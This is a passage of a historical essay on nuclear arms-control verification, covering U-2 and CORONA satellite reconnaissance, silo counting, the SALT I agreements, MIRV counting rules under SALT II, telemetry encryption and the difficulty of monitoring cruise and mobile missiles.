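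Daley argues that both sides' inspection numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The American record supports him. Officials considered figures from 1,715 down to five within four years, and they did not derive the later reductions from any agreed calculation of risk. McNamara said in April 1963 that the United States faced more risk without a test ban than with one. By that standard three inspections might have been acceptable, but the Joint Chiefs and many senators did not share his view. Burr and Montford doubt that agreement on a number would have been enough, because the two sides had not settled how inspections would work. The limits of seismology had created the original doubt, but by 1963 the larger obstacle was disagreement over how much doubt to accept.

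The delay in banning tests in the air was political. Experts from both blocs had accepted by 1958 that monitors could detect these tests, but Khrushchev turned down a partial ban for more than four years after Eisenhower first offered one.

Over the next three decades the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and India carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, roughly one a week by Richards and Zavales's count. Radioactive fallout declined sharply, although France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, China until 1980. Underground testing cost more than atmospheric testing, but it let the superpowers keep developing new warheads.

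## Reconnaissance satellites and the first strategic arms limits, 1955–1972

The Limited Test Ban Treaty did not limit how many nuclear weapons a country could own, or the missiles that carried them. To agree on such a limit, each government would have to count the other's forces. In the 1950s the United States could not do this, because the Soviet Union restricted foreign travel and most of its territory was beyond the reach of American radars and listening posts.

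President Eisenhower first sought Soviet consent to aerial inspection. His Open Skies proposal, made at a summit in Geneva in July 1955, called for the two countries to exchange plans of their military installations and allow each other to photograph them from the air. Soviet leaders rejected the proposal as espionage. They also had less to gain from it, because American maps, newspapers and budget debates already gave them much of what aerial photographs of the United States would show, while American planners had little comparable information about the Soviet interior.

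### The U-2 and the missile gap

The United States soon began taking photographs without permission. The U-2, a spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters, made its first flight over the Soviet Union on 4 July 1956, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Corona Comes in From the Cold* (1995). American planners hoped that Soviet radar would not track it well enough to support a diplomatic protest. But Soviet radar followed the first flight, according to an internal history that the CIA (1995) declassified. Moscow protested within days, and Washington suspended the flights.

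After that the U-2 flew over the Soviet Union only occasionally. The Soviet government did not complain publicly, since doing so would have revealed that it could not defend its own airspace. Eisenhower ended the overflights after Soviet forces shot down a U-2 in May 1960.

By then Americans were arguing about a "missile gap". The Soviet Union had tested the first ICBM in August 1957, and in the election year of 1960 critics charged that it was about to take a commanding lead. Officials had too few photographs to prove them wrong. In July 1960 CIA analysts judged about 45 per cent of Soviet land unsuitable for missile sites. They found that American aircraft had photographed 13.6 per cent of the rest since January 1959, and only 3.6 per cent of the eight areas where the analysts most expected to find missiles.

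Soviet ICBMs seemed to depend heavily on railways, so the analysts also measured how much of the rail network had been observed. Aircraft had photographed 11.5 per cent of the route mileage. Travellers had ridden trains along about 35 per cent, but a passenger could see only one side of the track, might pass at night or in fog, and could expect harassment from security police near sensitive sites. The analysts therefore counted only a fifth of that distance, or 7 per cent of the network, as observed. That left more than four-fifths of the network unobserved, even if the photographs and train journeys never overlapped.

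### How CORONA worked

The Air Force had been developing a family of reconnaissance satellites since 1956, and planned for some to send their pictures down by radio. The programme was late, and the press had guessed its purpose. In February 1958 ARPA, the new agency that would soon also run Project Vela, cancelled the part that seemed closest to success. A small group from the CIA and the Air Force then secretly restarted the cancelled work under the name CORONA, as a stopgap until better satellites were ready. They told the public that the launches belonged to a scientific programme called Discoverer.

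The designers dropped radio transmission and chose to bring the film back to Earth because they thought this was the surest way to get usable pictures quickly. The satellite flew in a near-polar orbit about 100 nautical miles up, so the Earth's rotation brought new territory into view on each pass. Its camera swept from side to side through an arc of 70 degrees, exposing one strip of ground after another. The ground moved past the camera at about five miles a second, or about 50 feet during an exposure of one five-hundredth of a second. The camera had to compensate for this motion to keep anything smaller than that from smearing.

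The exposed film wound into a capsule. When the satellite passed over Alaska, it ejected the capsule, which fired a small rocket to slow down, fell through the atmosphere behind a heat shield and opened a parachute. An aircraft then caught the parachute in the air near Hawaii. If the crew missed, the capsule floated in the sea for a day or more until a salt plug dissolved and let it sink, so that nobody else could recover it. But in July 1964 farm workers in Venezuela found a battered capsule from a failed mission, and the farmer took it apart to make household utensils and toys before American officers came to buy what was left.

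The first CORONA launch attempt, in January 1959, failed, and more than a dozen flights followed before one returned any film. Engineers never saw the failed hardware again, as Richard Bissell, who ran the programme for the CIA, pointed out, so they had to infer the fault from the data the satellite had radioed down, change something and launch another. On 18 August 1960 they launched the mission known publicly as Discoverer XIV, and an aircraft caught its capsule the next day. Its film covered more of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights together, and analysts identified 64 airfields and 26 new sites for anti-aircraft missiles. CORONA remained unreliable, and only 12 of its first 30 missions, from 1960 through 1962, were productive.

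### What the cameras could resolve

Ground resolution is roughly the size of the smallest thing a photograph can show. CORONA's first cameras had a resolution of about 40 feet, enough to find an airfield. By 1963 new cameras had improved this to 10 feet. The CIA's volume gives 5 feet for the last model, which first flew in 1967, while Air & Space Forces Magazine gives a final figure of 6 to 10 feet. From 1962 the satellite carried two cameras, one tilted 15 degrees forward and the other 15 degrees back. They photographed each place from two angles, so analysts could view it in three dimensions.

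Two other satellites complemented CORONA and then replaced it. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, a history based on declassified papers, describes their separate roles.

| Satellite | First launch | Task | Film capsules |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORONA | 1959 (first film in August 1960) | Search large areas for new sites | One, later two |
| GAMBIT | 1963 | Photograph a few known targets in detail, about as sharply as the U-2 | One, later two |
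| HEXAGON | June 1971 | Search areas as large as CORONA's with detail like GAMBIT's | Four |

CORONA could show that a missile site existed, and GAMBIT could then photograph it in enough detail for analysts to estimate what the missile could do. Other sensors collected information that photographs could not provide. For instance, listening posts, ships and aircraft around the Soviet Union recorded telemetry, the performance data that a missile radios to the ground during a test flight.

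### From photographs to counts

A photograph records a site on one day, and cloud often hides the ground. Analysts could still count silos because silos take a long time to build and do not move. Suppose that cloud hides a site on two missions out of three and that six missions fly each year. The chance that a silo is hidden on all six is $(2/3)^6$, or about 9 per cent, and the chance that it is hidden on all twelve missions over two years is below 1 per cent. A truck carrying a missile that stops in a clearing for a day can be photographed there on one mission at most, and analysts who find a truck somewhere else a month later cannot tell whether they have already counted it.

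Although submarines move, the shipyards that build them are hard to hide. CORONA satellites photographed Severodvinsk, the main Soviet yard for missile submarines, so analysts could watch for the launch of each new class and follow it to its bases.

A CIA memo (1970) reports that satellites found 215 new silos at existing Soviet ICBM complexes between March 1969 and March 1970: 48 for the heavy SS-9 missile, 138 for the SS-11 and 29 for the SS-13. CORONA found 169 of them. Satellites also found 65 SS-11 silos at two complexes built for shorter-range missiles, 57 of them with CORONA. In total, CORONA found 226 of the 280 new silos, or 81 per cent. The memo, prepared as material for a budget request, rounds this to 80 per cent and applies it to the whole "deployed ICBM force". It adds that without such information, speculation and infighting would reduce the intelligence agencies to "a state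 of chaos".

Analysts still had to infer some things. In *Evaluations of Soviet Surface-to-Surface Missile Deployment*, CIA analysts judged that the SS-13 would be deployed in groups of ten, although they could not firmly match launchers to the control centres they had found.

In September 1961, thirteen months after CORONA returned its first film, American intelligence agencies issued a new estimate of Soviet missile strength based mainly on its photographs. According to the CIA's editor, the estimate ended the missile-gap debate inside the agencies. In 1968 analysts reported: "No new ICBM complexes have been established in the USSR during the past year." The reliability of that claim depended on how thoroughly they had searched. Analysts could not have responsibly made it in 1960, when they had photographs of less than a seventh of the suitable land. By the mid-1960s CORONA had photographed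 every Soviet ICBM complex, and later missions continued the search for new ones.

The 1968 statement concerned complexes, not silos, so the Soviet Union could still add missiles quickly at sites the Americans already knew about, as the 1970 memo shows. But a treaty freezing the number of silos would depend on the same kind of evidence, since each side would have to be confident that the other had not dug more.

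### The agreements of May 1972

The United States and the Soviet Union opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in Helsinki in November 1969. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, the governments had done intensive research on how to verify an agreement without access to each other's territory. In Moscow on 26 May 1972, President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences and had no end date, and the Interim Agreement, which froze launchers for five years.

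| Limit | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed launchers for ICBMs | No new construction after 1 July 1972 | No new construction after 1 July 1972 |
| Launchers on submarines | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |
| Areas with missile defences | 2 | 2 |
| Interceptor launchers in each area | 100 | 100 |

The agreement, reproduced in full in NTI's *SALT I*, gives no total for land-based launchers. Each side relied on its own count of the other's silos. Each country could reach its ceiling on submarine launchers only by retiring older launchers, one for each launcher the Soviet Union added above 740 or the United States added above 656.

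The ABM Treaty (text at the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library) allowed one defended area around the national capital and one around a field of ICBM silos, each with a radius of 150 km. According to NTI, the two areas had to be at least 1,300 km apart, which made it harder to join them into a defence of the whole country. A 1974 protocol cut the number of areas to one. A nationwide defence would need large radars to track incoming warheads, and these take a long time to build and are easy to photograph. The treaty therefore limited the radars in each defended area. It also required each country to put any new early-warning radar on the edge of its territory, facing outwards, where it would be of little use for guiding interceptors.

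Both documents contain nearly identical articles on verification. Each party would use the "national technical means" at its disposal, and promised not to interfere with the other's or use "deliberate concealment measures" that would impede verification. The Arms Control Association notes that the ABM Treaty was the first to forbid interference with national technical means. The concealment rule did not require either side to change its current construction practices, so a shipyard that already covered its submarines could continue to do so. Six days before the signing, the American delegation stressed the rule's importance for places where submarines were fitted out or berthed.

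The two governments also created a Standing Consultative Commission, where either could raise a doubtful case in private before making an accusation in public.

### Why the limits covered launchers

Satellites could count silos and submarines, but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone or the spare missiles and bombs a country kept in storage. A limit on warheads or stockpiles would have required inspectors inside the other side's bases and factories, which the Soviet Union had refused to accept for a quarter of a century. The negotiators therefore chose to limit launchers, which they could check.

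They also had a military reason, since a stored missile was no use in a surprise attack. According to an internal CIA history (1975), American analysts began estimating Soviet launchers as well as missiles in late 1959, and treated the number of launchers as the more important figure. By the time the talks opened, they had been counting launchers for a decade and had good data for the unit that the treaty adopted.

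A limit on launchers restricts the power of a missile force only if the missiles stay much the same, and the Interim Agreement expressly allowed both sides to modernise and replace theirs. To prevent the largest changes, the negotiators barred both sides from converting silos for light missiles into silos for heavy ones, and from enlarging any silo by more than 10 to 15 per cent. A satellite might detect such construction work. But the two delegations could not agree on what a "heavy" missile was, and the Americans had to settle for announcing their own definition.

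American officials also considered limiting the load a missile could carry. Captain John Meceda, who followed their discussions for the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), the secret agency that ran the satellites, noted in 1969 that nobody had explained how to verify such a limit. The officials considered banning tests of missiles with several warheads, but left the question for later talks. Mobile ICBM launchers also remained outside the agreement. On 20 May 1972 the United States withdrew its proposal to ban them and said, in a statement that did not bind the Soviet Union, that it would consider their deployment inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

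### Doubts among the people who ran the satellites

The NRO thought that the American negotiators expected too much of its satellites. In January 1971 one of its officers wrote that its representative would have to "temper the optimism which all parties seem to evidence". A month later another complained that other agencies were speaking for the NRO about what its satellites could do, and that "patent optimism" was getting into the studies for the negotiators. The NRO asked for a formal consulting role so that it could correct them.

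The Space Review finds surprisingly little scepticism elsewhere in the American government, although many records remain secret. Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, said in 1972, while opening a classified museum display about CORONA, that confidence in intelligence had allowed Nixon to enter the talks and sign the treaty. The occasion gave him reason to be generous, but his agency's planning supports his claim. In the spring of 1969 the Nixon administration cancelled HEXAGON to save money. Roland Inlow, a CIA official, quickly wrote papers showing that the American proposals for the talks assumed that HEXAGON's photographs would be available. Nixon restored HEXAGON and cancelled a manned reconnaissance laboratory instead.

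The NRO's doubts were mostly about targets that moved or that looked like something else. In 1969 it planned four HEXAGON and four GAMBIT missions a year, and estimated that monitoring a treaty might require six of each. The extra HEXAGON flights would have searched built-up areas every six months for mobile missile defences. The treaty as signed banned mobile defences, but the NRO launched only three HEXAGONs a year in 1972 and 1973, and two a year in 1974 and 1975, so officials evidently did not think the search needed so many flights. The Space Review reads the decline as a sign that each satellite was doing more, though a flat budget may also have contributed.

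Disguised weapons were a harder problem. Some American defence technologists argued that the Soviet Union could upgrade its long-range anti-aircraft missile, the SA-5, to shoot down warheads. CIA analysts disagreed, and a Soviet official told the Americans in June 1970 that the upgrade would mean replacing almost every component. The treaty dealt with the danger by forbidding either side to test anti-aircraft missiles and radars "in an ABM mode", so that a violation would happen at a test range, which American sensors already monitored. The United States spelled out what it would count as such a test, for example firing an anti-aircraft missile in conjunction with an incoming re-entry vehicle.

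Major General Lew Allen, who ran several of the NRO's satellite programmes, was uneasy about this. In August 1972, three months after the signing, he wrote that an interceptor disguised as an anti-aircraft missile "poses difficult problems". Soviet crews often tested anti-aircraft missiles without telemetry, so a test without it would prove nothing, and a photograph would probably not show the difference. The government's sensors might therefore not always meet the standard of evidence it had announced.

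### Relying on satellites that officially did not exist

Neither government admitted that it photographed the other from space. The negotiators used the phrase "national technical means" to refer to the satellites without naming them. The American government did not publicly acknowledge its reconnaissance satellites until President Carter did so in 1978.

In May 1969, NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, proposed that the United States build an open satellite solely to check compliance with a treaty. The government could have used its pictures to challenge a violation in public, even if a secret satellite had found it first, without revealing the secret satellites. The administration turned the proposal down. NASA was right about the weakness of secret evidence, but an open camera good enough to settle a dispute would also have shown the Soviet Union roughly what American cameras could see.

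Secrecy also got in the way of the rule against interference. A Soviet missile-defence radar near Moscow once illuminated a low-flying American satellite that was collecting radar signals. The State Department wanted to protest, but the NRO objected that a protest would reveal what the satellite had recorded. Earlier, in 1970, the Soviet Union had tested anti-satellite weapons, and French newspapers had reported interference with an American satellite, though the NRO had no sign of any. When NATO allies asked whether the treaty would protect satellites, the NRO worried mainly that officials were discussing satellites at all.

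By December 1970 Soviet delegates also showed a wish to protect their own satellites, and both sides had informally accepted that neither would interfere with the other's. Fifteen years earlier Soviet leaders had rejected mutual photography as espionage. They accepted it under another name once they had cameras in orbit and did not need to admit foreigners.

### The twelve years between the first film and the treaty

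The Soviet Union first tested an ICBM in 1957, the American CORONA satellites returned their first film in 1960, and the two countries signed their first limit on launchers in 1972. Some of the twelve years after 1960 went into making the satellites dependable, since most CORONA missions failed until the end of 1962. Officials trusted the photographs enough to abandon the belief in a missile gap in 1961, but a freeze required the stronger confidence that no new missile complex had escaped notice. Analysts expressed that confidence openly in 1968. The verification lag for ICBM launchers was four years if measured to 1961, or eleven if measured to 1968.

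The better cameras of 1967 made verification easier, but the two governments were probably not waiting for them. In January 1964 President Johnson proposed exploring a verified freeze on strategic missiles and bombers. The Soviet Union, which had far fewer missiles, was not interested. Technical trouble had interrupted its ICBM programme in 1962, according to an American estimate published by the State Department, and a freeze would have left it permanently behind. It then built missiles quickly. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022) notes that by the time of the 1972 agreement the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in land-based ICBMs for the first time.

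The balance of interests had changed for the Americans as well. They were not building new launchers, and their next missile submarine could not enter service before 1978 or 1979. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), prepared to explain the agreement to American audiences, put Soviet output at eight or nine submarines a year. It estimated that without a freeze the Soviet Union could have had 80 to 85 modern submarines within five years, instead of the permitted 62. That estimate may be high, because it was made in defense of the agreement. Even so, a freeze would require the United States to give up little and might restrain the Soviet Union.

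Politics also caused shorter delays. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 put off the opening of the talks, which then took two and a half years.

The United States built reconnaissance satellites before there were strategic arms limits to verify, because it needed them anyway. Major Harold Coyle of the NRO wrote in October 1972 that intelligence collection would be aimed at threats to the country "whether covered by treaty or not". CORONA's last capsule came down on 31 May 1972, five days after the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement that relied on satellites. HEXAGON, which had first flown less than a year earlier, took over the search for new silos.

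## Multiple-warhead missiles that satellites could not count, 1968–1979

HEXAGON's photographs could reveal a new silo, but once the lid was shut they could not show whether the missile inside carried one warhead or ten. Most ICBMs carried one in the mid-1960s, so this mattered little then. It had become important by May 1972 because the United States was freezing the number of launchers while fitting its missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send each of its warheads to a different target. A re-entry vehicle is the cone-shaped shell that protects a warhead from heat as it falls back through the atmosphere.

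### How a MIRV missile works

The missile's rocket stages lift a small vehicle called the bus above the atmosphere and then fall away. The bus carries the re-entry vehicles, a guidance computer and a small engine. It aims itself, adjusts its speed and releases the first re-entry vehicle, which coasts to its target. Then the bus changes course slightly and releases the next. The changes can be small because the re-entry vehicles still have thousands of kilometres to travel. Adding 100 metres a second of sideways speed, less than 2 per cent of an ICBM's speed, moves the point of impact by roughly 100 km.

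The National Security Archive's *Multiple Independently Targetable Reentry Vehicles (MIRVs)*, which summarises a declassified history by the Livermore weapons laboratory, traces the bus to two American space vehicles that could place several satellites in different orbits. By 1962 the laboratories had also designed thermonuclear warheads small enough for several to fit on one missile. In 1966 the United States decided to enlarge the third stage of its Minuteman ICBM so that it could lift the extra weight. The resulting Minuteman III carried warheads of about 170 kilotons each, compared with 1.2 megatons for the single warhead on the first Minuteman.

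A satellite camera cannot see this equipment under the nose cone, and identifying the type of missile does not establish how many warheads it carries. The Soviet Union tested its RS-18 missile, which Americans called the SS-19, both with one warhead and with six.

### More warheads under a launcher freeze

The United States first tested a MIRV missile on 16 August 1968. According to Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, a history based on American records, US testing ended in the summer of 1970. He dates the first deployments to 1971 or 1972, but the first Minuteman III missiles entered silos in 1970. The Soviet Union began testing its own MIRVs in the summer of 1973 and deploying them in 1974.

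The launcher limits of 1972 did not slow this growth. The United States had kept 1,710 missile launchers since 1967. In June 1972 a White House official calculated that, with MIRVs, these would carry about 5,900 warheads, or roughly three and a half each, compared with 3,700 for the Soviet Union. Kieninger reports that once the Soviet Union had MIRVs too, it added about 500 warheads a year to its ICBM force. Between November 1978 and June 1979 it kept 1,398 ICBM launchers, while the number that counted as MIRV launchers rose from 576 to 608.

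MIRVs also made a surprise attack look more rewarding. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker must aim two warheads at a silo to be confident of destroying it. Attacking all the other side's silos would take 2,000 missiles with one warhead each, twice as many as the attacker has, but only 200 missiles with ten warheads each, leaving 800 in reserve. In a crisis, each side would have a reason to fire before it lost its missiles.

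### The flight test

A MIRV missile is easiest to recognise during a flight test, when the bus releases its warheads and radars can track the separate objects. A state could hardly rely on a new bus without several tests. An American intelligence estimate of July 1968 concluded that the United States could detect MIRV flight tests but could not later tell MIRV missiles from ordinary ones.

Detecting a missile test did not always show whether the missile could aim its warheads separately. In mid-1968 the Soviet Union began testing its largest ICBM, the SS-9, with several re-entry vehicles. The CIA's director, Richard Helms, judged that the SS-9 could scatter them around one target but not aim each separately. History News Network's *The Appalling Story of the Nixon Administration’s Decision to Bully the CIA* recounts how the White House, which wanted Congress to pay for missile defences, pressed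 him through 1969 to say otherwise, until he weakened his agency's estimates. Kieninger, by contrast, writes that the CIA had detected the first "footprints" of a Soviet programme to build separately aimed warheads (MIRVs). The Soviet Union did not conduct its first true MIRV tests until 1973, which supports Helms's judgement.

In October 1969, as arms talks approached, American officials considered banning the release of multiple objects in space. This would have stopped MIRV tests, but it might also have stopped American spy satellites, which dropped their film in capsules. Colonel Lew Allen of the NRO looked for a definition that would catch the weapons and spare the satellites. In a memo of 6 October, which The Space Review describes, he compared what an observer could measure:

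| Feature | Film capsule | Why it did not separate the two |
|---|---|---|
| Time of release | About one a week during a mission | A satellite could release its capsules much faster |
| Place of release | In orbit | No place was unique to film capsules or to weapons |
| Drag | High, so the capsule slows early in its descent | A country could test a weapon's re-entry vehicle with almost any drag |
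| Weight | Varied widely | A country could test a MIRV at almost any weight |
| Propulsion | A small rocket to leave orbit | MIRV systems would also have their own rockets |

Allen concluded that none of these features was "sufficiently unique" to define a verifiable ban. Even detailed knowledge of a re-entry vehicle would reveal little about the mechanism that released it. The next day Captain Meceda pointed out that if the United States could challenge any increase in the number of capsules on a Soviet satellite, the Soviet Union could challenge the first HEXAGON, which would carry four capsules instead of two.

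The memo showed that a treaty could not define a MIRV test by counting objects or measuring capsules, and that a government might disguise some experiments as satellite flights. It did not show that a government could hide a whole test programme this way. To check the warheads' accuracy, engineers would want flights on a missile's normal path, which the other side's sensors already monitored. Allen's office also had a reason to dislike a broad ban, because it had satellites to protect.

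### The short life of a test ban

Monitoring improved over time in most of the earlier cases, but with MIRVs it got harder. The best evidence came from tests, and a country that had finished testing could deploy the weapon without producing that evidence again. Checking deployed missiles would have meant opening them for inspectors, which the Soviet Union refused to allow. A ban therefore had to come before either side had done enough tests to trust the weapon.

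By June 1969 the United States had made seven MIRV test flights of Minuteman and planned 21 more over the next year. In April Senator Edward Brooke had urged President Nixon to propose an immediate halt to testing. Gerard Smith, who headed the American disarmament agency and would lead the delegation to the arms talks, proposed a broader plan called "Stop Where We Are", which would have frozen ICBM launchers and banned MIRVs and missile defences. He warned that leaving some weapons out of an agreement would only "divert the arms race into the permitted channels".

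The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that a moratorium "implies trust, in this case of an unpredictable adversary". Meceda reported another objection, that a ban would stop the United States but not the Soviet Union, because Congress would never pay for secret tests. Nixon did not let Smith present his plan to the Soviet side.

When the two governments exchanged offers in April 1970, each proposed a ban that suited its own position:

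| Activity | American offer | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
| On-site inspection | Required | None |

The United States had nearly finished testing, so its offer would have let it keep making and storing MIRVs while barring the Soviet Union from testing any. The Soviet offer would have let Soviet engineers catch up, because it allowed testing, the one activity outsiders could check, and banned the two they could not. By that summer the Soviet Union no longer had a reason to accept a ban on tests alone.

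### Was the obstacle verification or policy?

There is evidence that verification was a real obstacle. Allen failed to find a workable definition, and in October 1972 Major Coyle of the NRO called a MIRV ban "difficult to verify today", though by then American testing had been over for two years and the problem had become much harder. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird acknowledged in June 1969 that a ban was in the American interest, but opposed it that September because he doubted that the United States could monitor Soviet missile defences. MIRVs were meant to overwhelm those defences, so he did not want to give them up without being sure what the Soviet Union was building.

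The evidence that Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, wanted the weapon is stronger. Nixon told Kissinger in October 1969 that MIRVs were the only issue on which "we really want to hold the line". According to Kieninger, the two men added on-site inspection to the April 1970 offer because they knew the Soviet Union would reject it, letting them satisfy Congress without risking a ban. An advisory committee under John McCloy and a group of scientists including Wolfgang Panofsky and Jack Ruina had judged that American intelligence could safely monitor a MIRV ban without inspections. McCloy complained to Nixon that the offer could be criticized as unreasonable.

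The Livermore history lists "enhancement of a first-strike capability" among the benefits planners expected from MIRVs. In June 1972 Kissinger told senators that the United States would keep its lead in warheads even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs. The United States had by then agreed to a treaty that limited Soviet missile defences to two small areas. This removed the main public reason for building MIRVs, but the programme continued.

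The documents support the view that policy was a bigger obstacle to a ban than verification. The United States could have monitored a test ban reasonably well in 1969, and the White House did not want one. But Kieninger worked from American sources and accepts that nobody knows whether Moscow would have agreed to Smith's plan. The Soviet delegation did not raise MIRVs at the first talks in Helsinki, and its later offer suggests it wanted to test before it accepted limits.

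Kissinger soon wanted the limits he had helped to prevent. In March 1973 he said that without limits on Soviet MIRVs "we are going to have an unbelievable strategic problem". That May he proposed a freeze that would have stopped tests of MIRVs on Soviet ICBMs while letting the United States keep its MIRVs, and Brezhnev flatly rejected it. Kissinger privately called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward".

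### Counting by type

Harris, in *Breakout Part I*, a draft study for the American disarmament agency, observed that negotiators were tempted to limit what they could verify, even when other things mattered more to the strategic balance. Launchers were the obvious example. Negotiators on the next agreement, SALT II, tried to limit warheads using what their sensors could see.

In November 1974 President Ford and Brezhnev agreed in Vladivostok to limit each side to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which 1,320 could have MIRVs. A year later, American officials still listed MIRV verification as unresolved, according to a document in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. President Carter and Brezhnev signed the finished treaty on 18 June 1979.

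The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, reproduced by The American Presidency Project, counts missiles by type. If a country has ever flight-tested a type of missile with two or more independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type counts as a MIRV missile, whatever it carries. Every launcher of a type developed and tested for such missiles also counts, except those at test ranges. Each side therefore only had to identify the type and keep track of its flight tests, without looking under the nose cone.

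Two missile fields in Ukraine, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, held both MIRV and single-warhead missiles in silos that looked much alike, so the negotiators counted every launcher there as a MIRV launcher. For launchers that either side built or converted later, the treaty required a visible difference between those for MIRV missiles and those for single-warhead missiles.

The table shows the limits and the totals that each government declared on the day of signature.

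| Category | Limit | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| All missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, falling to 2,250 in 1981 | 2,283 | 2,504 |
| MIRV launchers plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 | 1,049 | 752 |
| MIRV launchers on land and submarines | 1,200 | 1,046 | 752 |
| MIRV launchers for ICBMs | 820 | 550 | 608 |

Suppose that the Soviet Union, which already had 608 ICBMs with several warheads, converted 250 silos from single-warhead missiles to the RS-18 and put only one warhead on 100 of the new missiles. It would then have 758 ICBMs with several warheads, which is under the limit of 820. But the treaty would count all 250 new missiles, for a total of 858, which is 38 over the limit. The Soviet Union could convert at most $820 - 608 = 212$ silos. American analysts would only have to recognise the conversion work, since a silo counted from the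 stage at which that work "first definitely indicates" its purpose.

The limits were also nested. A country that used its full allowance of 820 MIRV ICBM launchers could have $1{,}200 - 820 = 380$ MIRV launchers on submarines and $1{,}320 - 1{,}200 = 120$ bombers with long-range cruise missiles. To have more of these bombers, it had to give up MIRV missiles.

### Limiting the number of warheads per missile

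Counting launchers by type did not limit how many warheads each missile carried, so the treaty also barred both sides from testing or deploying an existing type of ICBM with more re-entry vehicles than it had carried in any test before 1 May 1979.

| Missile | Based | Most re-entry vehicles in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III (US) | Land | 7 |
| Poseidon C-3 (US) | Submarine | 14 |
| Trident C-4 (US) | Submarine | 7 |
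| RS-16, or SS-17 (USSR) | Land | 4 |
| RS-18, or SS-19 (USSR) | Land | 6 |
| RS-20, or SS-18 (USSR) | Land | 10 |
| RSM-50, or SS-N-18 (USSR) | Submarine | 7 |

Each side could also introduce one new type of light ICBM, with at most ten warheads. Together the two rules capped Soviet ICBM warheads at 8,778, with ten on each of 820 missiles and one on each of the remaining 578. Some American projections for the mid-1980s were as high as 14,000, or ten warheads on every Soviet ICBM launcher.

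Other clauses closed loopholes in the limit. A country could put a bus through the manoeuvres for releasing twelve warheads while releasing only ten, so the treaty limited the number of release manoeuvres in a test, including those that released nothing. A country could also test a powerful missile with one very light warhead, leaving room to add others later. The treaty therefore required that, on an ICBM with one re-entry vehicle and a device for aiming it, the vehicle weigh at least half of the missile's throw-weight.

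Some of the rules were hard to verify. The United States had tested Minuteman III with seven re-entry vehicles but deployed it with no more than three, and it promised not to test or deploy it with more than three during the treaty. The Soviet Union could watch for new tests but could not see inside American silos, so it had to trust the promise about deployment. An existing ICBM counted as a "new type" if its length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight changed by more than 5 per cent, and SIPRI doubted that sensors could measure so small a change in throw-weight with much confidence.

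### Reading the other side's test data

Both governments depended on telemetry to check compliance with these rules. Telemetry includes readings such as a missile's acceleration and engine pressure. After June 1970 the United States used a satellite called RHYOLITE, in addition to listening posts, ships and aircraft, to intercept Soviet signals.

A simplified example shows how such readings could reveal a missile's load. Suppose a bus weighs 1,000 kg with its warheads and its engine pushes with a force of 1,000 newtons, so it accelerates at 1 metre per second squared. If it releases a 200 kg re-entry vehicle, the same force on the remaining 800 kg gives 1.25 metres per second squared. An analyst who knows the force can calculate the vehicle's weight from the change in acceleration, and can count the releases by counting the jumps.

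This method depended on the Soviet Union leaving its signals readable. In *Breakout Warning*, a secret study for the American disarmament agency, Perry (1977) warned that American monitoring, apart from photography, ultimately relied on Soviet communications and electronic signals remaining open to interception. The Soviet Union encrypted the telemetry from some of its missile tests in the 1970s. The 1972 agreements forbade deliberate concealment that impeded verification but did not mention telemetry.

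SALT II reached a compromise under which each side could transmit its missile test data in any way it liked, including in code, but neither could deliberately deny the other telemetry "whenever such denial impedes verification". The treaty did not list which readings verification required. A side that could not read a signal would struggle to prove that it contained data needed for verification, and a detailed complaint might reveal which signals that side could read.

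The Senate never voted on SALT II. In January 1980, days after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, Carter asked for a delay. Both governments later said they would respect the treaty's limits, but President Reagan abandoned it in 1986. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the Soviet violations he cited included encryption and a second new type of ICBM, the SS-25. The dispute over the SS-25 was partly about whether its throw-weight differed by more than 5 per cent from that of an older missile, the kind of question that readable telemetry could help to answer.

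Counting by type continued after the treaty. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty*, the text of the 1991 agreement that followed, counts each missile of a new type as carrying the largest number of re-entry vehicles that type has carried in a flight test. By then the two sides had also agreed to let inspectors look at the missiles themselves.

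## Cruise missiles, mobile missiles and the turn to on-site inspection, 1972–2026

Satellites could count silos, but during the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union developed cruise missiles, which are small, and truck-mounted ballistic missiles, which move. Both were much harder to count from orbit.

### Missiles that satellites could lose

A cruise missile is a pilotless jet aircraft that carries a warhead. The American Tomahawk was about six metres long and half a metre wide, and a submarine could fire it from a torpedo tube. It needed no silo, and satellites could not see it inside a warehouse or below a ship's deck. Its nuclear and conventional versions looked alike from outside. Outsiders also struggled to determine its range, because engineers can test a long-range cruise missile over a short distance.

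A mobile launcher is large enough for a satellite to photograph, but only when it is in the open. If a launcher leaves its garage just after a satellite passes and drives at 30 km an hour for four hours, it could be anywhere within 120 km, a circle of about 45,000 square kilometres, slightly more than the area of Denmark. Roads would narrow the search, but the launcher could also park under trees. Armies want mobile missiles because an attacker cannot destroy a launcher he cannot find. Negotiators needed a way to count the missiles without making them easy to attack.

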